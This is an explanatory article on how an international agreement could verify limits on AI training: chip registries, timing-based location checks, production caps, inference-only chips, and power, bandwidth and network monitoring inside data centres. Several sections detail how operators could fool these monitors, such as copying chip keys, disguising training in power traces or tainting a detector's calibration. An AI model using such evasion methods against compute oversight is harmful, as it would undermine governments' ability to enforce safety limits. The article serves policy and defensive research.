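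A chip returned on time was probably not on another continent, which is what enforcers of export controls need to know. Its return is weaker evidence that a government is complying with a treaty, because a government with a secret cluster 50 km from the declared site could remove the chip from the cluster and still deliver it on time. Inspectors can find out whether a chip was in its declared building only by visiting without warning or watching the building continuously.

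A chip's entry ends when inspectors certify its destruction. The draft agreement bans destroying chips without oversight, and Baker would have inspectors and cameras monitor the process. As a simpler alternative, he suggests keeping old chips in monitored storage until they are useless.

### What a signal's travel time proves

A chip can be moved the day after an inspection, so a verifier would also like to check its location remotely. GPS is a poor choice. Researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals often cannot get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines this method in detail.

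The verifier sets up "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. Cryptographers call the resulting limit a distance bound:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

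Suppose a chip registered in Singapore responds to a landmark there in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because a response from there would take at least 30 milliseconds, whatever equipment the owner has.

A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the owner may have delayed the reply, or the message may have taken an indirect route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Such delays are common enough that a strict speed-of-light test might fail to confirm the location of more than half the chips that are where they should be.

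The verifier can narrow down a chip's location further by assuming a realistic signal speed. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and ordinary network traffic is slower. But an owner could then cheat by leasing a direct private cable, which would make a distant chip respond as quickly as a nearer one on the public internet. Only a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum rules out this kind of cheating, because no signal can travel faster.

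The method's precision ranges from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending mostly on how many landmarks are nearby. That is usually enough to identify a region, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one across town. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which timing ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. A landmark very close to the chips could locate them far more precisely, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). That paper also describes how a chip could measure its own location and report only that it is inside a permitted area, which would suit owners who want to keep their sites secret.

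All of this depends on the key staying secret. Under the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), each chip has its own private key, and the landmark checks the signature before it accepts the timing. But the timing shows only where the key is. If someone copies the key out of a chip, they can put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will respond quickly and correctly while the chip trains a model in Beijing. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each random number to the real chip, and the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

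H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from a state that has physical possession of the chip. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats the warning in its 2026 *Summary* of their work. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by measurable features of its hardware instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

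Location checks are unlikely to be too expensive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A rough version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. However, a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to messages, so its owner could divert it on the way to the data centre without the landmarks detecting it. IAPS therefore recommends combining location checks with a registry of which chips should be responding, and from where.

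### How many chips to check

Suppose the registry lists 20 million chips and somebody has secretly taken 10,000 of them, which is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. One chip in 2,000 is missing, so a single random check has a 99.95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is 0.9995^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, that figure has to fall to 5 per cent:

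*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9995 ≈ 6,000

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts.

| Chips missing out of 20 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 60,000 | about 92,000 |
| 10,000 | about 6,000 | about 9,200 |
| 29,000 | about 2,100 | about 3,200 |
| 100,000 | about 600 | about 920 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing. If the 10,000 missing chips had come from a registry of 2 million, 600 checks would be enough. The sample must also be random across the whole registry, because an owner who could declare one building off limits would take the chips from there.

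Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. At that rate, six people could do 6,000 checks in a year, and repeating those checks every month would take 72 people. His own scheme needs more inspectors because they also check the chips for traces of forbidden training. He estimates that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

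A gap between the registry and the chips inspectors find doesn't prove theft, because owners also lose chips, scrap them without reporting it and mistype serial numbers. In 6,000 checks, inspectors would expect to find about three gaps left by stolen chips. If one registry entry in a thousand is wrong for reasons like these, they would also find about six innocent gaps. The whole registry would contain 20,000 innocent gaps, twice the number of chips the cheat took. Inspectors would have to investigate every gap, and a cheat could try to pass off each missing chip as a clerical error. Keeping the registry accurate may therefore be harder, and more important, than carrying out enough checks.

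Sampling cannot find chips that were never registered, whether they were smuggled, made in secret, or bought before the registry began and never declared. Finding them requires another method.

### An upper limit on training

A complete registry sets an upper limit on how much training each owner can do, however skilled or secretive they are, because chips perform a limited and known number of operations per second. The Asterisk article takes this point about chips from OpenAI researchers writing in 2020.

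The ceiling must err on the high side. The earlier estimate that a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900 H100s assumed 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit numbers. At full utilisation with 8-bit numbers, about 1,600 would be enough. No real cluster performs that well, but the calculation lets a verifier conclude, without seeing any workloads, that an owner with fewer than 1,600 H100s did not complete such a run on its own chips within a year.

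The ceiling applies to companies that own chips, but many developers rent them. A company that owns no chips could have used any that were for hire, so the registry alone gives it a very high ceiling. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. These audits would lower the ceiling for developers that rent. They would also reveal who a cloud company's customers are and how much each one rents, though not what they compute.

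A large owner's registry entry is no evidence that the owner has avoided a forbidden training run. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is about 60 times the threshold.

The registry can still give early warning about them. If a company with 1,000 H100s orders 19,000 more, the registry shows the order before the chips arrive. At 40 per cent utilisation, the enlarged cluster would need nearly five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Other governments would have that long to ask what the chips were for. An audit of the finished model would come too late to prevent the training run.

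### An illustrative chip schedule

A registry can apply different rules to different owners. The schedule below illustrates how a treaty could copy the chemical weapons system, but it is not an existing proposal. It assumes a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and measures each owner's total holdings across all sites in H100-equivalents.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre AI chips at least as fast as an H100 | Slower data-centre AI chips | Gaming and workstation chips that can train models |
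| Registration | Every chip, from the factory | Every chip, from the factory or the owner's first declaration | None, but makers report total output |
| Owner's declaration | Twice a year, above 160 | Once a year, above 160 | Once a year, above 1,600 |
| Checks | Above 1,600, random inspections on site and regular location checks | Above 1,600, random requests to send in chips | Only if there are grounds for suspicion |
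| Sales | 14 days' notice, confirmed by buyer and seller | Report within 30 days | Sellers report orders above 160 |
| Disposal | Inspectors watch | Certificate from a licensed recycler | No special rule |

A holding of 1,600 is the smallest that could complete a forbidden run in a year under the most cautious assumptions. The declaration threshold is a tenth of that, following the ratio in the chemical treaty's Schedule 2. Because the tiers depend on performance, a new product would fall into one of them on the day it went on sale, and governments would not have to add it to a list first.

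Under these rules, a university with 100 H100s would appear in the registry and report any sale, but it would not have to make declarations or accept routine inspections. A start-up with 1,000 would also declare its holdings twice a year. A cloud company with 100,000 would undergo regular location checks and unannounced visits.

A group of cheats could try to stay below the thresholds. Eleven companies with 150 chips each would have 1,650 between them, and none would have to make a declaration. Their Tier 1 and Tier 2 chips would still be listed individually in the registry, so a verifier could look for companies that share an address, a parent company or a supplier. In Tier 3, the verifier would have only makers' totals and large orders to check. The schedule leaves this gap to avoid monitoring everyone who buys a gaming computer.

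### Lawful owners of many chips

One objection to a registry of everyone with thousands of AI chips is that it would mostly burden companies that have done nothing wrong. Most large holdings of these chips run chatbots, search engines and other ordinary services, and Shavit notes that the same chips are useful for work such as climate modelling.

Defenders of the registry can accept this, because owners would not have to justify their work or stop any of it. The chemical treaty works the same way. A company that makes phosgene for plastics has to report its output, and the report is not treated as an accusation. Most of the duties would fall on data-centre operators, which Shavit argues are well suited to tracking their chips and reporting transfers. He would exempt individual buyers as long as their share of the chips stayed small. The Asterisk article also favours light rules aimed only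 at the largest projects, which a handful of companies can afford, and suggests that other countries would be more willing to enforce such rules.

The drawbacks are limited. Two weeks' notice would slow sales, inspections would take staff time, and competitors or foreign governments might learn how much computing power a company has. Such disclosure could be serious for a military site, but it matters less for commercial cloud companies, which often announce their new data centres anyway.

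The greater difficulty with lawful use is proving it. If a cloud company spent the whole year answering search queries, a chip count could not prove that it had obeyed the training limits, even if every chip was present and passed every location check.

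## The view that production itself should be capped or changed

A government that has registered every AI chip still cannot tell whether the owner of 100,000 chips has kept to the training limits. One response is to stop companies from making chips that can train large models. Any new chip of this kind would then break the agreement, wherever inspectors found it, and they would not need to know what its owner had run on it.

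Two proposals apply this idea to different degrees. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) mainly limits training, but it also puts chip production under supervision and stops it where supervision fails. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) outlines for general readers a "hardwired pause", which would replace today's AI chips with ones that can only run finished models.

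### Why production is easier to check than use

A chip can switch from inference to training in minutes without any visible change, whereas a chip factory takes years to build and depends on suppliers in several countries. One extreme ultraviolet lithography machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, according to Eichengreen and colleagues, and its maker, ASML, gets the mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A government that wanted a secret factory would have to obtain and maintain such machines without the suppliers or foreign intelligence agencies noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert plant could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling production because a chip factory, unlike a data centre, is not easy to hide.

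Halting AI chip production completely might require less supervision than tracking every chip. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, argues that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough. Some plants that make AI chips also make phone processors, so inspectors would have to check that those plants had not resumed making AI chips. The article describes this as feasible because the two kinds of chip are easy to tell apart.

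Stopping production would also keep the supply of chips available to a cheat from growing. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and at that pace it would grow about 35-fold during a three-year ban on large training runs. A cheat who secretly controlled a thousandth of 20 million H100-equivalents would start with 20,000 and, with the same share, have about 700,000 three years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, finds that a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner because computing power keeps accumulating while everyone complies.

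The AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the premise that limits on use are hard to verify. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages and work logs. This would require no new technology, but it would be about as intrusive as an audit can be.

### MIRI's draft agreement

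The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are far below the largest training runs of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

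A low limit is harder to verify, because 290 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university departments and start-ups but hardly any hobbyists. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and reach 10^24 in about five years. Full utilisation with 8-bit numbers would cut the five years to about one. But a cheat who managed to link 100 of these clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days, so inspectors would also need to know who was buying the chips.

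New production would continue, and inspectors would track the chips from the factory to the monitored sites. *If Anyone Builds It* publishes notes on a treaty article on production, under which chip sales between members would normally be approved. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face more scrutiny, because a chip typically lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing for much longer. The notes warn that a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the treaty could not buy chips or equipment from members, but they could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members also banned that.

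Under MIRI's scheme, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, any factory that inspectors could not track would stop production. They add that governments could halt all production in the worst case. The treaty notes also discuss a total ban, in case monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would also deprive permitted uses of new chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to confirm that they had closed or switched to other products.

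The draft reserves its strongest production measures for cases where tracking fails. While production continues, the draft relies on checks inside data centres, where inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for these inspections.

### The hardwired pause

The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write a working paper from early October 2026. It has more than two dozen authors, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with Fithian and Holliday. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause frontier training but do not trust each other.

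Factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only ones. Governments would meanwhile register nearly all existing chips and check that owners were not using them for forbidden training. As inference-only chips became available, owners would retire the old ones. The pause could last ten years or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

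| | MIRI's draft agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored above 10^22 | No new frontier models for about ten years |
| New chips | Allowed if inspectors can track them | Inference-only |
| Existing chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents together must be at a monitored site | Registered and monitored, then retired |
| Size of a serious violation | About 290 H100s for 100 days | Hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years |

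The last row explains much of the Berkeley group's optimism. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To train a model well beyond it, a cheat would need even more computing power and would have to pass the work off as ordinary inference the whole time. That is much harder to hide than a run of 10^24 FLOP, but the hardwired pause also tolerates much more. A country that was behind could secretly train a model close to today's best with a smaller violation than the one Fithian describes.

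### How to make a chip poor at training

Training and inference both pass data forward through the model's layers. Training also requires the chip to work backwards through the layers and store a new value for every weight. Holliday describes an inference-only chip as one that restricts the operations needed for training and specialises in those needed for inference.

Making chips slower is not enough to prevent large training runs, because a developer can use more of them. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls that were meant to limit training in China. It has about a seventh of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so a developer would need about seven H20s to replace each H100, or roughly 200,000 for a run that takes 29,000 H100s. The H20 also has plenty of fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticises the controls for leaving China with a capable inference chip.

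Another option is to lock chips so that they load only models whose weights the treaty body has cryptographically signed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre suggests a related but broader approach, with legal caps on the computing power used for both training and operation, backed by security features in the chips like those in modern phones. A lock on which models load leaves the training circuits in place, so a state that has the chips could try to break it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a paper on chips that slow down only when necessary, notes that most mechanisms for enforcing limits are still policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

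The most drastic design builds an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. An ordinary AI chip stores weights as numbers in memory, which can be overwritten. In a hardwired chip, the weights are part of the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon, so the owner cannot update them or load another model. The restriction therefore doesn't depend on a lock that someone could break. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that chips tied to particular models already exist.

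Hardwiring could also make factory inspections easier. An inference chip that can load different models may have the same high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplying circuits as a chip that can train them. A hardwired chip does not fetch its weights from memory, although it still needs some memory for the text it is processing. If most new chips were hardwired, factories would need much less high-bandwidth memory, and large orders for it would look suspicious. Inspectors would still have to compare the chips with the approved circuit design. Because a chip contains billions of transistors, inspectors would need a reliable way to find any hidden ones that made training possible.

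With hardwired chips, a developer that improves its model has to order new chips, and customers who want the improvement have to replace their old ones. A $12,000 chip, for example, would cost $2,000 a month if a better model made it obsolete after six months, but $200 a month if it stayed in use for five years. Frequent new models are the main reason these chips are unattractive today, and a pause would remove much of that drawback. Even during a pause, however, if someone discovered a dangerous flaw after production, the developer could change the instructions and filters around the model but not the weights.

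The new chips would also take time to arrive. Yoon and colleagues quote a warning that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI accelerators take even longer to displace old ones. Until then, governments would have to either allow some production of training-capable chips or accept a shortage.

### How long the old chips would last

The pause has little effect on a company that already has enough chips for a forbidden run, until those chips are gone. How long that takes depends on how many fail and how many their owners retire. If a fraction *r* of the remaining chips leaves service each year, the number left after *t* years is:

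chips left = starting stock × (1 − *r*)^*t*

The table assumes a starting stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and no new training-capable chips. The lowest rate, 0.45 per cent, is the replacement rate found in the study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. The other rates are assumptions. A rate of 10 per cent represents much heavier wear, 30 per cent roughly matches an average service life of three years, and 50 per cent would require a deliberate scrapping programme.

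| Chips leaving service each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Years until fewer than 200,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 19.6 million | 19.1 million | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 11.8 million | 7.0 million | 44 |
| 30% | 3.4 million | 560,000 | 13 |
| 50% | 630,000 | 20,000 | 7 |

Even the 20,000 chips in the bottom row could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. Breakdowns would barely reduce the stock during the pause, so the plan depends on owners giving up working chips.

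Retiring chips at a fixed age would cut capacity later but more abruptly. If capacity had doubled every seven months until production stopped, about 70 per cent of it would be less than a year old. If every chip were retired at five years old, about 70 per cent of the original capacity would still be in service four years after production stopped, and none after five. But owners usually retire chips because better ones are available. During a pause they would have reason to keep old chips longer, unless inference-only chips were so much cheaper to run that switching to them saved money. Governments might therefore have to buy back old chips or order owners to scrap them, with inspectors watching the destruction.

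A secret stock would not shrink on that schedule, because a cheat would ignore the retirement rules. At the lowest failure rate, a cheat with 100,000 hidden chips would still have about 96,000 after ten years. The Berkeley authors themselves warn, in the English version of their article published by Mint, that a pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. Fithian expects most chips to be easy to trace, partly because businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to reduce their bills, but this is less reassuring about governments with secret programmes.

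Until the old chips are gone, somebody has to check how owners use them. Fithian says researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools will take time to become reliable. *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists what would be needed to be confident that ordinary chips were doing only inference, such as accounting for more than 95 per cent of their computation. The writer knew of no prototype that met any of the proposed standards. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests as a last resort. They would lose the income from inference on those chips.

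### Lost value and market power

The Berkeley authors intend their plan to slow AI progress, but they want to preserve the economic benefits of existing models, which could keep answering questions and writing code throughout the pause. For scientific work that needs training-capable chips, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their projects and carry them out openly. Inspectors would still have to check how those chips were used, but only at selected sites.

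Investors have already reacted to milder proposals. On one day in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected that a pause in developing new models would not materially slow growth, because current models could continue to serve customers. A ban on making training-capable chips would hurt chipmakers much more, since it would take away their main AI products before they had replacements to sell. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up beneficial AI capabilities.

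Some people who favour slowing AI development still oppose a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's great benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that reducing the risk enough would take many years of slowdown. He names MIRI's draft as one possible basis for a deal.

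A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage and shape regulation, and so prevent competition. The hardwired pause would make this problem worse, because newcomers could not train a rival frontier model and customers with hardwired chips could not switch developers without buying new hardware. The Berkeley paper concedes that approved developers could become "privileged monopolists" and says that regulation would have to stop them from exploiting their position. Price controls or compulsory licensing might help, but regulators would also have to decide which models to approve, and those decisions would be worth a great deal of money to the developers.

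### AI research on inference-only chips

People can get more capability from a model without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can use more computing power for inference by sampling many answers, letting the model reason for longer or combining several models. It argues that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can show frontier-level capability this way. For example, if a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 60 independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of at least one success. Cheap inference-only chips would lower the cost of making so many attempts.

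AI systems that do AI research are a more serious challenge. Inference-only chips would, as Holliday argues, block self-improvement through the training of new models, whether a person or an earlier model ran the training. But a model on such a chip could still write code, generate training data and suggest more efficient methods. Researchers could test some of these on gaming computers or in the scientific preserves, and the results would help anyone with a secret stock of training-capable chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a run that took 29,000 H100s at the start of a ten-year pause would take fewer than 30 at the end.

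The draft agreement addresses this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. That would slow improvements in training methods, but it would require far more access to people and their work than counting chips at a factory does.

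## The view that chip counts need checks inside data centres

Some researchers would keep the chip registry but also want evidence of what the chips did, which no count can give. They include Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues as one of the field's three major works.

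Nobody can observe a training run that did not happen. Shavit's solution is a form of compute accounting, in which owners prove what their chips did until too little time is left for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier must also check that the declared jobs obey the rules. They describe six layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips, such as a secure log of their activity
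- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips
- analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running some of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, and if several are used, a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more development and testing. The other three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose staff are loyal and good at lying.

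### How much chip time an owner must explain

A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 290,000 of them, or 5.8 per cent. To rule out such a run, the verifier must account for more than 94 per cent of the site's chip time. The general formula is:

share to account for = 1 − (chip-days the run needs ÷ chip-days available)

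| Site and threshold | Chip-days the run needs | Share to account for over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 42% |
| 50,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 94% |
| 50,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP, full utilisation with 8-bit numbers | 58,000 | 98.8% |
| 500,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 99.4% |

Unexplained chip time also adds up. If the site with 50,000 chips left 3 per cent of its chip time unexplained, it would have 150,000 spare chip-days after 100 days, too few for the run, but enough after 200 days, when it would have 300,000. Ten such sites working together could reach 300,000 in 20 days.

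An operator could also exaggerate how long its lawful jobs took. If the jobs ran at 40 per cent utilisation but the operator declared 37.5 per cent, it could hide about 6 per cent of the chip time, enough for the whole forbidden run. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting how efficiently a given job should run is an open research problem.

However, the verifier can check a random sample of chip time instead of examining 94 per cent of it. If a forbidden run takes up 5.8 per cent of the chip time, 50 checks of random chips at random moments have a 95 per cent chance of landing on the run at least once. Under the more cautious 8-bit assumption, about 260 checks would give the same chance. The difficulty is establishing what each chip was doing at the moment of the check. The methods below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

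| Method | What the verifier measures | What the inspector learns | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Electricity used by a chip or site | When chips are busy and the likely type of work | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | Operators can disguise training |
| Bandwidth limits | Speed of links between groups of chips | The network's layout | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Some training methods need little communication |
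| Network taps | Fingerprints of the data on a cable | Timing and volume of traffic | Designs only | A tap at the boundary misses work that stays inside |
| Memory snapshots | Fingerprints of model weights in memory | Whether the weights match a declared run | Needs secure chips and more research | Older chips lack the security features |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job gives the declared result | Pass or fail, if the computer is secure | Needs a computer both sides trust | Other work may have run alongside |
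| Full inspection | Code, records and staff accounts | Potentially everything | Available now | Exposes secrets |

### Power readings

Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference rises and falls with users' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the rated power unused, compared with about 21 per cent for inference. An operator can easily disguise average power by slowing training down or keeping inference chips busy, so researchers look for regular changes in power use that are harder to hide. In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a lower-power period when they exchange results. Each training step also ends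 with an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. The update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Several tests from 2026 measure how well this works. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from the chips' own sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on these readings and tested it against 20 families of disguise, excluding each family from the training examples when testing against it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cables.

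Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but his system learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole site.

| Study | Test | Main result | False alarms | Hardest disguise |
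|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of other work | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training, one H200 | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | Part of the 3% error | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught |
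| Kimpson and colleagues (site meter) | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected | 1% | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixed a little training with a lot of real inference. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added parameters and so makes the optimiser update very short. They added a rule to check for the brief dip in power that the update still causes.

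Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. With the slowest, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 940,000 chip-days instead of 290,000, so the cheat would have to hide 19 per cent of the 50,000-chip site's time instead of 5.8 per cent.

False alarms would be hard to manage at that site. If each chip had its own probe and Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, inspectors would get about 136,000 alarms a day. They could look for alarms on many connected chips at once, since finishing the run in 100 days takes about 2,900 chips. A 3 per cent error rate would also distort the account of chip time by wrongly labelling about 150,000 chip-days of lawful work as training, about half as many as the forbidden run needs.

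Kimpson's approach can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used for the threshold made the system miss one form of hidden training completely. Testing with a known example would not have revealed the fault, because the system still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, and it raised no extra alarms on honest work. All the AI work in his recordings also used a model with only 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models a treaty would cover.

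The chips' own sensors are already in place, but the operator's software reads them and could replay old readings from innocent work. An external probe avoids this problem but needs access to every server. A site meter is easier to install, and in the simulations a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough. The best disguise against it varied the amount of work in each training step, which in small experiments raised the computing power needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. A large enough battery could defeat the meter by smoothing out the site's power use, without changing the training, but Kimpson and colleagues did not model one. Other equipment that cycles about once a second could also set off false alarms.

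A power meter is worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that one 16-bit operation on an Nvidia A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros uses less energy because fewer transistors switch. A hidden 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator could therefore declare work that fills 42 per cent of a chip's capacity, choose data that reduces the energy it needs, and use the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work during the other 58 per cent of the time.

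The meter would show a total that honest work could explain. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

Power readings can also reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. An operator would have more reason to object to a probe that takes millions of readings a second than to a site meter that takes two a second.

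### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier could try to make large training runs impractical, rather than detect them, by using the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart propose, which have only a slow link to the outside. One group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A faster run would need many groups to train one model together and keep exchanging updates over their slow links.

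Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each group sends a two-byte number for every parameter after each training step, or 200 gigabytes in total. Text is much smaller, because models produce it in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up a few bytes each. Online services often wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya and colleagues, but even then a group that produced 100,000 tokens a second would send only about 20 megabytes a second. A link limited to that speed would take nearly three hours to send a group's update from one training step, and more than 30 years to send its updates from a run of 100,000 steps.

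Scher and Thiergart think such limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, which makes them one of the more practical methods.

Progress in distributed training could undermine the limit. If each group in the example trained alone for 500 steps before sending its updates, the run would spend about 23 days on communication instead of 30 years. The model might learn less from each step, but the run would be feasible. The verifier could respond by requiring operators to add the formatting after the text has crossed the link. This would allow a limit about 50 times lower, which would raise the communication time from 23 days to about three years. A limit that low would cause problems for lawful services that handle images or video, and cheats could still compress their updates.

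### Network taps

Baker and colleagues would use taps to check whether the traffic between chips matches the declared work. Harack and colleagues propose "digital perimeters". Cankaya and colleagues describe these as committing an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic, and have designed a device for the boundary of a data centre, where its network meets the outside world.

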